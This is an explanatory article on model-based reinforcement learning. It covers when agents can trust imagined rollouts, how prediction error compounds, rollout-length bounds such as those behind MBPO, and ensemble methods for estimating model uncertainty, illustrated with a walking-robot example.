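# When an agent should stop trusting its own imagined rollouts

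## What is an imagined rollout, and why does its error grow?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model of its environment, which it uses to estimate what an action would lead to before taking it. An imagined rollout is a chain of these estimates, in which the model predicts the next state, predicts another from that one, and so on, without any contact with the real environment. Rollouts are easy to generate, and a robot's fall in one causes no damage. But they are inaccurate, often more so the longer they run, and an agent that chooses actions by their imagined results will tend to choose some whose results the model has overestimated.

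### The walking robot

The state, s, of a four-legged robot learning to walk is a list of numbers giving its joint angles, body tilt and speeds at one moment. Its action, a, is the set of commands it sends to its motors. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (Lambert, Pister and Calandra, 2022) uses walking data from a commercial quadruped, the Unitree A1, and represents each state as 52 numbers and each action as 60. After each action the robot receives a reward, r, a single number such as the distance it moved forward minus a penalty if it fell. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state.

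The robot's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The value function, V(s), is the return the robot can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The value is high when the robot is in mid-stride and low once it has begun to topple, even before it has lost any reward.

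The robot could learn V by walking until it fell, many times over, and averaging the returns. Most algorithms instead update their estimates after a single step. They add the reward just received to γ times the current estimate of V for the new state, and move the estimate for the old state towards that total. Estimating a state's value partly from the agent's own estimate of the value of later states is called bootstrapping. It needs much less experience, but a mistake about one state spreads to the states that lead to it.

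### From one step to many

Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *World Models* that researchers use the term "world model" for many kinds of simulator, but that in model-based reinforcement learning it means, more narrowly, a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a predictor of the reward. Some world models work with physical quantities such as joint angles. Latent world models work in a feature space that a neural network has learned, often from camera images.

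The network usually learns to predict one step ahead. The robot's log contains many transitions, each with a state, an action and the state that followed. The network predicts the next state from the current state and action, and training adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the logged next state. Every input state during training is one the robot actually visited.

An imagined rollout starts from a real state, and the model predicts every state after that. To predict three steps ahead with a model f, the agent computes f(f(f(s₀, a₀), a₁), a₂), so the second and third predictions start from the model's own output. One-step training does not make the model accurate on inputs that are already slightly wrong.

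### What agents do with rollouts

The oldest use of imagined rollouts is as extra training data. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes Dyna, an architecture that applies the same learning rule to real experience and to experience generated by a world model. Sutton tested it on a 6 by 9 grid maze with a reward only at the goal. The system took 0, 10 or 100 imagined steps for every real one. With 100, it had generally found the shortest path by its fourth trip to the goal. Imagined steps could spread information about the reward back through most of the maze within one trip, while without them each trip extended the learned route back from the goal by only one step.

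Sutton's imagined experience was only one step deep, so errors could not build up. Later systems run longer chains of imagined steps. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) cites Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 as recent examples of policies that learn from imagined rollouts alone, without using the environment during the policy update.

Value expansion uses the model more sparingly, to improve the figures towards which bootstrapping moves the value function. Feinberg, Wan and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Based Value Expansion for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, add up the imagined rewards over a short horizon (the number of steps a rollout runs) and let the value function stand for everything after it. With a horizon of three steps:

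V(s₀) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³V(s₃)

A longer horizon depends more on the model and less on the value function, and Feinberg and colleagues treat its length as a measure of how much they trust the model. The rollout ends in an imagined state, where a value function trained only on logged states may be inaccurate. In their experiments, this mismatch could cancel the rollout's benefit even when the model was perfect, so they also trained the value function on imagined states.

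An agent can also plan at decision time. The robot imagines many sequences of actions, scores each by its predicted return, and picks the best. In model predictive control (MPC), it executes only the first one or few actions, observes where it ended up, and plans again.

These uses differ in how long a mistake lasts. In MPC, a flawed plan affects the robot until the robot replans. A policy trained on flawed rollouts keeps the flaw. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that the flaw can persist after deployment, when the robot no longer uses the model.

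### Ignorance and chance

How good the predictions are depends on the training data's support, which is the region of states and actions the data cover. Wang and colleagues observe that a dataset may hold many observations of a scene but few outcomes for a particular action in it. For example, a robot that has walked past a staircase a thousand times without climbing it has plenty of data about how stairs look but none about what happens when it lifts a leg onto one.

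If the robot can keep acting in the world, a bad prediction about stairs can make it fall, and the fall then enters the data, where it can help correct the model. Offline reinforcement learning removes that correction because it learns a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further access to the environment. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the problem to a shift in the states from which the model has to predict. The new policy or the planner visits its own mix of states, which may be far from the mix the old policy recorded in the dataset.

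The robot faces two kinds of uncertainty. On loose gravel its foot slides sometimes by one centimetre and sometimes by three, and it couldn't predict which even with unlimited data. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. The robot's uncertainty about stairs is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026) write in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* that epistemic uncertainty vanishes in the limit of infinite data. Only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to distrust the model. A model that predicts the right spread of slides on gravel is a good model of gravel, even though no single prediction from it will be exact. A wide spread of predicted outcomes could come from either kind of uncertainty, so estimating the epistemic part separately takes special methods.

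### Compounding error in numbers

Compounding error is the growth of prediction error along a rollout as each step starts from the previous step's flawed prediction. Two toy systems, each with a single number x as its state, show how much this growth can vary. In the first, x grows by a tenth at every step, so the next value is x′ = 1.1x. A robot starting to topple briefly behaves roughly like this. In the second, x loses a tenth of its value and gains 1 at every step, so x′ = 0.9x + 1, like the speed of an object under friction and a steady push. Suppose both systems start at x = 10 and the learned models use multipliers that are 0.02 too high, 1.12 and 0.92.

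| Steps | Truth, 1.1x | Model, 1.12x | Error | Truth, 0.9x + 1 | Model, 0.92x + 1 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.00 | 11.20 | 0.20 | 10 | 10.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 25.94 | 31.06 | 5.12 | 10 | 11.41 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 1,174 | 2,890 | 1,716 | 10 | 12.46 | 2.46 |

After one step the two models are equally wrong, so a test of one-step accuracy at the starting point could not distinguish the two cases. In the growing system, the prediction is about 20% too high after 10 steps and about two and a half times the true value after 50. In the settling system, the true value stays at 10 while the prediction rises towards 12.5, so the error levels off at 2.5.

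The general rule takes one line. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in a single step, and let L be the most by which the model can stretch the gap between two inputs (mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant). The error after the next step is then at most the old error, stretched by L, plus a fresh ε:

eₖ₊₁ ≤ L·eₖ + ε

*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) unrolls this from zero initial error into an upper limit of ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹) after K steps. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that the error stays bounded if L is below 1 and grows at most linearly if L equals 1, while the limit grows geometrically if L is above 1. When L is below 1, the limit never exceeds ε/(1 − L). For the settling system that is 0.2/(1 − 0.92) = 2.5, exactly where the error levels off. Real rollouts often have less error than the limit because errors can partly cancel.

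Lambert and colleagues ran a fuller version of this comparison with neural networks. They built simple linear systems whose stability they could set with one parameter, and trained models on 100 trajectories at a time. In stable systems, the error rose over a short horizon and then levelled off. In truly unstable ones, it diverged too fast to plot. More noise in the environment raised the error without making it diverge faster, and the size of the network and training set had little effect on these systems. The usual account, in which error multiplies without end, is therefore too pessimistic for stable systems. But a flat error curve isn't necessarily safe, because in most of their cases the predictions were already useless for control when the error levelled off.

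Better training can lower ε, but sometimes it cannot do much about L. In a chaotic system, small differences between starting points grow exponentially, and an accurate model has to reproduce that growth, so its L cannot be small. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), which concerns neural networks that solve physical equations, finds that training on whole rollouts reduces later errors but makes single steps somewhat less accurate. It also finds that the error still grows geometrically when the dynamics are chaotic.

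When a robot walks, its feet hit things, and *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) notes that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact, even when the single-step error is small. If the foot clears the edge of a stair by a millimetre in the rollout but catches it in reality, the next prediction will still have the robot upright when the real one has tripped.

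### Model exploitation

An agent that optimises against its model makes the problem of model error worse, because it searches through many possibilities and keeps the one with the best predicted return. Suppose the robot compares 1,000 plans that are all truly worth 10, and the model's scores have independent, bell-shaped errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The winning plan will score about 13.2. The model is unbiased on average across all the plans, but it overestimates the plan the robot carries out by more than three standard deviations. Model exploitation is this tendency of a policy or planner to choose actions that look good only because the model is wrong about them, and it is why average accuracy understates the danger. Wang and colleagues make the same point about confidence estimates, which can be right on average but wrong on the plans that the planner selects.

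*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives the best-known early example. It trained a policy to dodge fireballs inside a learned imitation of a video game, where the score was the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. With the model's randomness turned almost off, the policy averaged 2,086 in the imitation but only 193 in the real game, less than the 210 averaged by a policy that moved at random. At that setting the imitation never produced a fireball, so the policy could not learn to dodge them. Turning the randomness up made the imitation harder to exploit, and the policy trained at the best setting averaged 918 in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game.

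*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines a model as exploitable if it reverses the real environment's ranking of some pair of policies. For environments with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that such a reversal exists for almost any imperfect model once the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that give every policy the same value or preserve the true ranking exactly. Many of the reversals may be too small to matter, but the theorem shows that a low prediction error alone does not guarantee a correct ranking.

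### What "stop trusting" can mean

Suppose the robot plans 30 steps ahead and its rollout reaches the unfamiliar stairs at step 12. One option is to truncate the rollout there, either because the horizon is fixed at that step or because a measure of uncertainty has passed a threshold. If the robot then uses the value function V to estimate the return from the remaining steps, it relies on V instead of the model, and V may be no more accurate about stairs than the model is.

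The agent could instead keep all 30 steps but lower the estimated value of states and actions where the model is uncertain, an approach called pessimism. The robot would then take the route over the stairs only if the model predicted a much higher reward for it than for the flat route. A gentler version gives uncertain steps less weight in training. Both are separate from the discount factor, which shrinks distant rewards regardless of the model's uncertainty.

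Replanning limits how long the robot acts on a rollout, but it doesn't make the rollout more accurate. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which presents a planning method, found only small gaps between predicted and actual returns on the task it examined, and suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step are likely reasons. But each new plan starts from the same model, so if the model is wrong about stairs every time, the robot can still move onto them despite replanning.

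Lastly, when a policy exploits an error in the model, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends collecting more real-world experience and retraining the model. This is the only one of the four responses that improves the model itself, but offline reinforcement learning does not allow it.

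## How long a rollout do the error bounds allow?

The compounding-error bound built from L and ε applies to predicted states, but an agent deciding how far to simulate needs a bound on the error in return. The basic result connecting the two is the simulation lemma, which bounds the difference between a policy's value in the model and its value in the real environment. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traces the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002).

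### From one-step error to lost return

The lemma measures a model's error by how much probability the model puts in the wrong place. If the robot's foot really slips on 5% of steps and the model predicts 8%, the model has misplaced 3% of the probability. This quantity is the total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions, and from here on ε stands for its largest value over all states and actions. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and r_max, and the model predicts rewards perfectly. Then for any policy and any starting state,

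|V_real(s) − V_model(s)| ≤ γ·ε·r_max/(1 − γ)²

The square comes from adding up errors over time. The model can misplace up to ε of probability at each step, so after t steps its forecast of where the robot is can be wrong by as much as tε. That can change the expected reward at step t by up to tε·r_max, which discounting reduces to γᵗ·tε·r_max. Summing over all t gives the formula above. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. A larger value increases the bound in two ways, because the model has more steps on which to err and each error has more later steps to affect.

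With γ = 0.99 and an ε of just 1%, the upper bound on the error in the value estimate is 99 r_max. The largest possible return is r_max/(1 − γ), or 100 r_max, so the estimate could be almost entirely wrong and still satisfy the lemma.

Part of that is slack in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that the sum keeps adding ε at every step, even after the total misplaced probability has reached 1. They instead track the share of probability on which the model and environment still agree, which is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ after t steps. For the same 1% error, this gives a bound of about 50 r_max. The bound can't be lowered without further assumptions, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case, the real agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while the model gives it a 1% chance at each step of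 moving permanently to a state with no reward. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes the result to mean that improvements must come from the model's training objective, since there is little room left to tighten the analysis.

The lemma's ε is a maximum over all states and actions, including ones the agent has never tried, and Luo and colleagues note that it is hard to measure. They give a second version that uses the model's average error on the logged data instead. That average is a poor guide to the model's error under a policy that behaves differently from the one that produced the log, so the second version adds a penalty for the difference between the two policies.

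### Branched rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, used bounds of this second kind to study how long a rollout should be. Their theorems need a few symbols:

- π is the policy the agent is now training, and π_D is the earlier policy that collected the data.
- η(π) is the true expected return of π, and η̂(π) is its expected return in the model.
- ε_m is the model's average total variation error on the states that π_D visits, taken at the time step where that average is worst.
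- ε_π is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the actions of π and those of π_D.
- r_max is the largest possible reward.

Theorem 4.1 covers rollouts that run for the whole task inside the model:

η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − 2γ·r_max(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)² − 4r_max·ε_π/(1 − γ)

If a new policy improves the return in the model by more than the two subtracted terms combined, it must also improve the real return. But these terms are large. With γ = 0.99, ε_m = 0.05 and ε_π = 0.1, they total 4,990 r_max, and the theorem contains no horizon to adjust.

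The paper's remedy is the branched rollout, which starts from a state the agent actually visited and runs for k imagined steps under the current policy. The robot might start from a mid-stride position in its log and imagine the next five steps. Sutton's Dyna, with its single imagined steps, is the case k = 1. Janner (2020) explains the trade-off in choosing k in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, an article for a wider audience. The logged states are ones the old policy tended to visit. A longer rollout lets the new policy reach the states it would visit itself, but also lets the model's errors accumulate.

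Theorem 4.2 expresses this trade-off, with η_branch(π) for the return that the branched rollouts predict:

η(π) ≥ η_branch(π) − 2r_max·( γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + (γᵏ + 2)ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ) )

The last term contains the sum ε_m + 2ε_π because the proof assumes the worst about how the model will do on the new policy's states. Theorem 4.3 drops that assumption. It uses ε_m′, the model's error on the states that the new policy itself visits:

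η(π) ≥ η_branch(π) − 2r_max·( γᵏ⁺¹ε_π/(1 − γ)² + γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′/(1 − γ) )

### The best fixed horizon

The horizon that Theorem 4.3 recommends is the k that makes its penalty smallest. Multiplying the large bracket by (1 − γ) does not change which k that is, and it lets the first two terms merge:

γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) + kε_m′

Going from k steps to k + 1 lowers the first term by exactly γᵏε_π and raises the second by ε_m′. The extra step is worth taking as long as γᵏε_π is larger than ε_m′, so the best horizon is about

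k ≈ ln(ε_π/ε_m′)/(−ln γ)

With γ = 0.99, ε_π = 0.1 and ε_m′ = 0.05, that is ln 2/0.01005, or about 70 steps.

The same calculation on Theorem 4.2 gives a very different result. An extra step still removes γᵏε_π from the bound, but now adds ε_m + 2ε_π. Since γᵏ is at most 1, the step always adds more than it removes. The best k is therefore 0, which means never using the model. Janner and colleagues point this out, and it is why they looked for a less pessimistic measure of model error.

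They could not measure ε_m′ on the training data, because those data come from the old policy. So they trained models on data from one policy, kept improving the policy, and measured the models' error on each new version. The error rose as the policy moved away from the old one, but more slowly when the model had more training data. They therefore approximated ε_m′ as ε_m plus ε_π times the measured slope. For example, an error of 0.03 on the old data, an ε_π of 0.1 and a slope of 0.2 give 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.05, the value used above. The case for using the model therefore depends partly on an experiment, since by the mathematics alone it would be better not to use it.

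A horizon of 70 steps sounds like a usable answer until one looks at the size of the penalty, which for the same values changes with k as follows:

| Imagined steps, k | Penalty in Theorem 4.3, in multiples of r_max |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,990 |
| 15 | 1,870 |
| 70 | 1,690 |
| 200 | 2,268 |
| 500 | 5,013 |

At the best horizon, the theorem guarantees that the true return is no more than 1,690 r_max below the predicted one. Because no return can exceed 100 r_max, this holds for every policy and every model, so the guarantee is empty. Both errors would have to be about 17 times smaller for the penalty to fall even to 100 r_max.

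NeurIPS accepted *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), but two reviewers touched on this weakness. One asked how tight the first bound was and found no discussion of it, and the other thought the conclusions "somewhat limited" for the space the analysis took up.

In the formula, the best horizon depends only on the ratio of the two errors, so shrinking both by a factor of 17 would leave it at 70. The formula supports a rollout only if ε_m′ is below ε_π, meaning that the model must be wrong by less than the policy has changed. Halving the model's error adds about 69 steps when γ is 0.99 and about 7 when γ is 0.9. This suggests lengthening rollouts as data accumulate and the model improves. It doesn't justify any particular length, because the horizon that minimizes an upper bound on the loss may not minimize the actual loss.

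### Measuring error by distance

Total variation can also penalize a robot's model as heavily for a small error as for a large one. If the true knee angle after a step is 30.0 degrees and the model predicts 30.1 with certainty, the two distributions do not overlap, so ε is 1, the same as if the model had predicted 90. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the predicted probability to match the true distribution, a tenth of a degree in this example.

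With this measure, they extend the earlier limit ε(1 + L + L² + …) to environments with randomness, and show that L can be the smaller of two numbers, the model's stretching factor and the real environment's. For a fixed policy, the resulting limit on value error is

γ·K·Δ/((1 − γ)(1 − γL))

where Δ is the largest one-step Wasserstein error and K is the most the reward can change per unit of distance between states. When L is 1, the simulation lemma's (1 − γ)² reappears. With γ = 0.99, an L of 0.9 makes the limit about 11 times smaller, while an L above roughly 1.01 leaves no finite limit at all. Long rollouts are therefore much easier to justify for a system that settles than for one that topples. But L is itself a worst case over all states, and a legged robot that settles while standing will topple at the edge of a step.

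### The MBPO algorithm

The practical method that Janner and colleagues built is called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO. It does not compute k from any theorem. Its world model is a group of seven neural networks trained on different resamplings of the data, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state and reward. The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that normally works without a model. MBPO then repeats the following steps:

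1. Train the seven networks on all the real transitions collected so far.
2. Take one action in the real environment and store the result.
3. Draw 400 states at random from the stored data. From each, run a k-step rollout under the current policy, picking one of the seven networks at random for each prediction, and store the imagined transitions separately.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times on the imagined transitions.
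5. Return to step 2, and after 1,000 real actions go back to step 1.

The researchers set the rollout length k by hand for each simulated body. It stayed at 1 throughout training for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and an inverted pendulum. For the one-legged Hopper, it was 1 until epoch 20 (an epoch is 1,000 real actions), then rose steadily to 15 by epoch 100. For the four-legged Ant, it rose to 25 over the same period, and for Humanoid it reached 25 only at epoch 300. Later work reused such schedules with small changes. For example, *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications to Antenna Control* (2022) spread Hopper's rise to 15 over epochs 20 to 150.

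MBPO learned far faster than methods without a model. On Ant, its performance after 300,000 real steps matched SAC's after 3 million. It learned Hopper in the equivalent of 14 minutes of real time. Giving SAC as many updates per real step did not make it learn as fast, so the imagined data accounted for some of MBPO's speed.

In the tests of rollout length on Hopper, raising the length k from 1 to 15 worked best, but keeping it at 1 throughout training kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still reasonably accurate, but the policy learned less well from them than from shorter ones. At 500 steps the predictions were too inaccurate for effective learning. The researchers also replayed a 450-step hopping sequence through the model 1,000 times, and the predictions spread until the hopping rhythm was no longer recognisable.

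These results agree with the theory that very long rollouts are bad, but differ on how much the first imagined step helps. That step lowers the penalty by only half a percent in the table above, yet it accounted for much of the improvement in the experiments. This is probably because imagined data let the agent make many more updates without overfitting its limited real experience, an advantage the theorems leave out.

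Short rollouts also seemed to limit model exploitation. On Hopper, the model's predicted returns for a trained policy correlated closely with the real ones. On the other tasks, the model tended to underestimate returns, whereas it would overestimate them if the agent were exploiting it.

### When one step is already too many

Single-step rollouts depend on an accurate single-step model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran MBPO with k = 1 on two collections of simulated tasks that share a physics engine. On six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the collection on which MBPO first became known for good results, it performed as well as the original version with longer rollouts. On six of fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, it never improved on a random policy, although SAC alone learned them. In the Gym tasks, the model's error settled well below 25% of the size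 of the quantity it was predicting. In the failing tasks, it settled above 25%, and in two hopping tasks above 100%.

Their first explanation was that severe model error made even one imagined step unrealistic. A year later, in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) traced that error to two faults. The networks learned rewards and state changes together, and in the failing tasks the two had such different scales that the networks hardly learned the rewards. Predicted rewards collapsed towards zero, and the value function collapsed with them. Predicting the change in state instead of the next state also made the predictions unstable. Correcting both faults let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks they examined, with no change in the horizon.

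This supports the suggestion in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that compounding is blamed too much. The paper starts from the claim that error grows only linearly with the horizon. This is compatible with the quadratic growth in the simulation lemma if we measure error as a share of the largest possible return, which itself grows with the horizon. The paper suggests that the problem may instead be the one-step error, because the losses that practitioners minimise do not control the kind of error the theory assumes, and shortening the rollout does not change that.

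Better models allow longer rollouts, but researchers still have to choose the length. *WIMLE* (2026) presents a world model that estimates its own uncertainty, yet it still sets a horizon between 1 and 8 steps for each task by trial, starting at 1 or 2 on easy tasks and at 8 on hard ones. On a task where a humanoid runs over hurdles, training stayed stable with horizons as long as 40. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), which trains robot policies that take camera images and written instructions, compares 10, 25 and 50 steps and uses 50 by default. Its robots receive a reward only when they complete a task. The paper suggests that a longer rollout is more likely to reach a success, and so give the policy something to learn from, provided the compounding error stays acceptable. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning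 Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also describes settings with fixed datasets where short rollouts themselves cause failure.

### Two horizons instead of one

MBPO's rollout length k sets both how far the new policy can move from old states towards the states it would visit itself and how many model predictions go into the training data. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses a separate horizon for each.

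A 20-step "distribution rollout" starts from a logged state and follows the current policy, as in MBPO. It supplies states that the current policy would plausibly visit. The agent then samples some of these states and starts a 5-step "training rollout" from each, which it uses to estimate value with Feinberg and colleagues' value expansion. Because the model is a neural network, the agent can also calculate how a small change to the policy would alter that estimate, and adjust the policy accordingly.

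The second horizon is short because the calculation passes backwards through every imagined step, multiplying the effects of each. Over many steps, the result can become so erratic that learning breaks down, however accurate the model is. The first horizon can be longer because a starting state only has to be typical of where the policy goes, not the exact state that would have followed in reality. But the two horizons add together, so a training rollout that starts at the end of a distribution rollout reaches 25 steps away from any real observation.

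Kubo and colleagues tested the combination on ten tasks, and it did better than either kind of rollout alone. When they varied the horizons one at a time, a fairly long distribution rollout did better than none, and 5 was a good length for the training rollout among values from 1 to 9. They also retrained the value function from scratch in five environments and compared its estimates with real returns. In three, adding distribution rollouts made the estimates clearly more accurate, especially early on.

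The biggest gain was in computing time. On five Gym tasks, the method took between 3.3 and 5.2 hours for 500,000 real steps. MACURA, a descendant of MBPO that adjusts its rollout length during training, took between 33 and 104 hours for similar or slightly worse results. The comparison with MBPO's style of training is less decisive because every variant in the ten-task experiment made one update per real step, far fewer than MBPO normally makes. The variant with only distribution rollouts improved when the researchers allowed it more updates, though the run took longer.

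### Error depends on where the rollout goes

Both horizons are fixed, and the bounds behind them reduce a model's accuracy to a single number. Wang and colleagues cite MACURA as a challenge to the assumption that a model is equally accurate everywhere. Suppose the robot starts 90% of its rollouts on a flat floor, where ε_m′ is 0.01, and 10% beside the stairs, where it is 0.5. The average error is 0.059. With ε_π = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the formula for the best horizon gives about 52 steps everywhere. The same formula gives about 229 steps on the floor and none beside the stairs when it is applied to each place separately.

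Some later bounds hold only inside a region where the agent trusts the model, so they avoid averaging the model's error on the floor with its error on the stairs. Choosing the horizon by starting point would still not be enough, because a rollout that starts on the floor may reach the stairs twelve steps later.

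## How can an agent tell where its model is unreliable?

To judge a rollout step by step, the agent needs an estimate of the model's error at each imagined state. It can't calculate the error directly because it doesn't know the true next state. Instead, it usually estimates the error by training several models on the same experience and measuring how much their predictions differ.

### Probabilistic ensembles

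Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple recipe. Each network outputs two numbers for every quantity it predicts, a mean μ and a variance σ². If y is the outcome in the log, training minimises

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

A larger σ² shrinks the first term, so an error adds less to the loss where the network has predicted a wide spread. The second term grows with σ², which stops the network from predicting a wide spread everywhere. The loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error at that input. If the robot's foot slides 1 cm half the time and 3 cm the other half on gravel, the best output is a mean of 2 cm and a variance of 1 cm².

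A single network of this kind can estimate the randomness in outcomes, but not the uncertainty that comes from having too little data. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, point out that its variance takes arbitrary values on inputs unlike the training data. They therefore train five networks, each on N transitions drawn at random with replacement from the N in the log, so a typical sample contains about 63% of the logged transitions, some more than once. The networks learn similar patterns where data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ where there are no data because training doesn't force them to agree there.

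Resampling the training data may be unnecessary. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that it made their results worse, and that random starting weights and a random data order made the networks differ enough. Combining several networks with predicted variances seems to matter more. When Chua and colleagues compared types of model on four simulated control tasks, this combination did best on three, and a single network without a predicted variance did worst.

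### Chance and ignorance in one formula

To draw a prediction from an ensemble of M networks, pick one member m at random and then draw y from its distribution. For that member, the average of y² is σₘ² + μₘ². Averaging over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean, μ̄, gives the total variance:

Var(y) = (1/M) Σ(σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄² = (1/M) Σσₘ² + (1/M) Σ(μₘ − μ̄)²

The average predicted variance is the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

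Suppose five networks predict how many centimetres the robot's foot will slide. On gravel, which the log covers well, their means are 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and each predicts a variance of 1. On a wet stair, which the log does not cover, their means are 1.0, 3.5, 2.0, 0.5 and 3.0, and each happens to predict a variance of 0.1. The overall mean is 2.0 in both places. The variance of the means is (0 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0 + 0)/5 = 0.004 on gravel and (1 + 2.25 + 0 + 2.25 + 1)/5 = 1.3 on the stair. Adding the predicted variance, which represents chance, gives totals of 1.004 and 1.4. These are not very different, but disagreement between the networks accounts for less than 1% of the total on gravel and 93% on the stair.

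### Measures of disagreement

Agents have to turn the members' outputs into a single number. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several measures for this, including the largest standard deviation any member predicts, the largest distance between two members' means, and the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which is the square root of the total variance above.

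Other measures compare whole predicted distributions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared each member's distribution with the mixture of all of them, but this comparison has no exact formula. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), which introduced MACURA, instead averages a divergence over all pairs of members. An agent can calculate this average quickly at every imagined step. If two members predict the same variance σ² and their means are a distance d apart, the divergence between them is d²/(8σ²), so the same gap between means counts for more when the members predict less noise.

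| Measure | Gravel | Wet stair |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0.004 | 1.3 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Largest distance between two means | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Average pairwise divergence | 0.001 | 4.1 |

The largest predicted deviation ranks the two places in the wrong order. It still did nearly as well as the ensemble's standard deviation in Lu and colleagues' tests, probably because their simulated environments had no randomness. Any variance the networks predicted there came from difficulty in fitting the data. On real gravel, the measure would steer the robot away from ground that the model represents accurately.

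Measures that take a maximum tend to rise as ensemble members are added, because a larger ensemble is more likely to include an extreme prediction. Lu and colleagues found that the ensemble's standard deviation and variance changed least with its size, which makes them easier to tune. Some researchers still prefer a maximum because it is cautious. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the largest gap between any two members' predicted rewards.

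### Alternatives to an ensemble

A Gaussian process predicts from the logged transitions most similar to the present one, and its predicted variance grows as the similarity falls. It also has an error guarantee that neural networks lack. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) notes that if the true dynamics are smooth enough, as judged by a known measure of similarity, the error stays within a set multiple of the predicted standard deviation with high probability. But the computation required rises steeply with the amount of data, and the usual smoothness assumptions fit poorly when a foot hits the ground. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, a Gaussian process slightly outperformed the ensemble at balancing a pole on a cart but was too slow to run on the three larger tasks.

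Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. The agent runs it several times on the same input, switching off a different random set of units each time, and uses the spread of the outputs to estimate uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that ensembles gave estimates as good as or better than dropout's.

An agent can also measure how far a state and action lie from the nearest ones in the log, but this distance doesn't directly measure the model's error. Lu and colleagues found that ensembles were better at detecting large prediction errors than at detecting distance from the data, and that ensembles could be confident far from the data. They suggest that model-based methods may succeed partly because of accurate predictions outside the data, which a strict distance rule would discard.

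Another option is to train a second network to predict the first one's errors. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, note that this can detect errors an entire ensemble shares, but requires training and maintaining an additional model. The second network also needs examples of errors on data the first was not trained on, which are hardest to get in places the agent has never visited.

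### Trajectory sampling

An ensemble makes five predictions at every step, so the agent needs a rule for continuing the rollout. Chua and colleagues use trajectory sampling, which makes 20 copies of the current state and draws each copy's next state from one member's distribution. In TS1, each copy picks a new member at random at every step, as in MBPO. In TS∞, each copy keeps the same member throughout. TS1 mixes uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to ignorance, but TS∞ lets the agent separate them by grouping the copies by member. The spread within a group then estimates chance, and the spread between group averages estimates ignorance.

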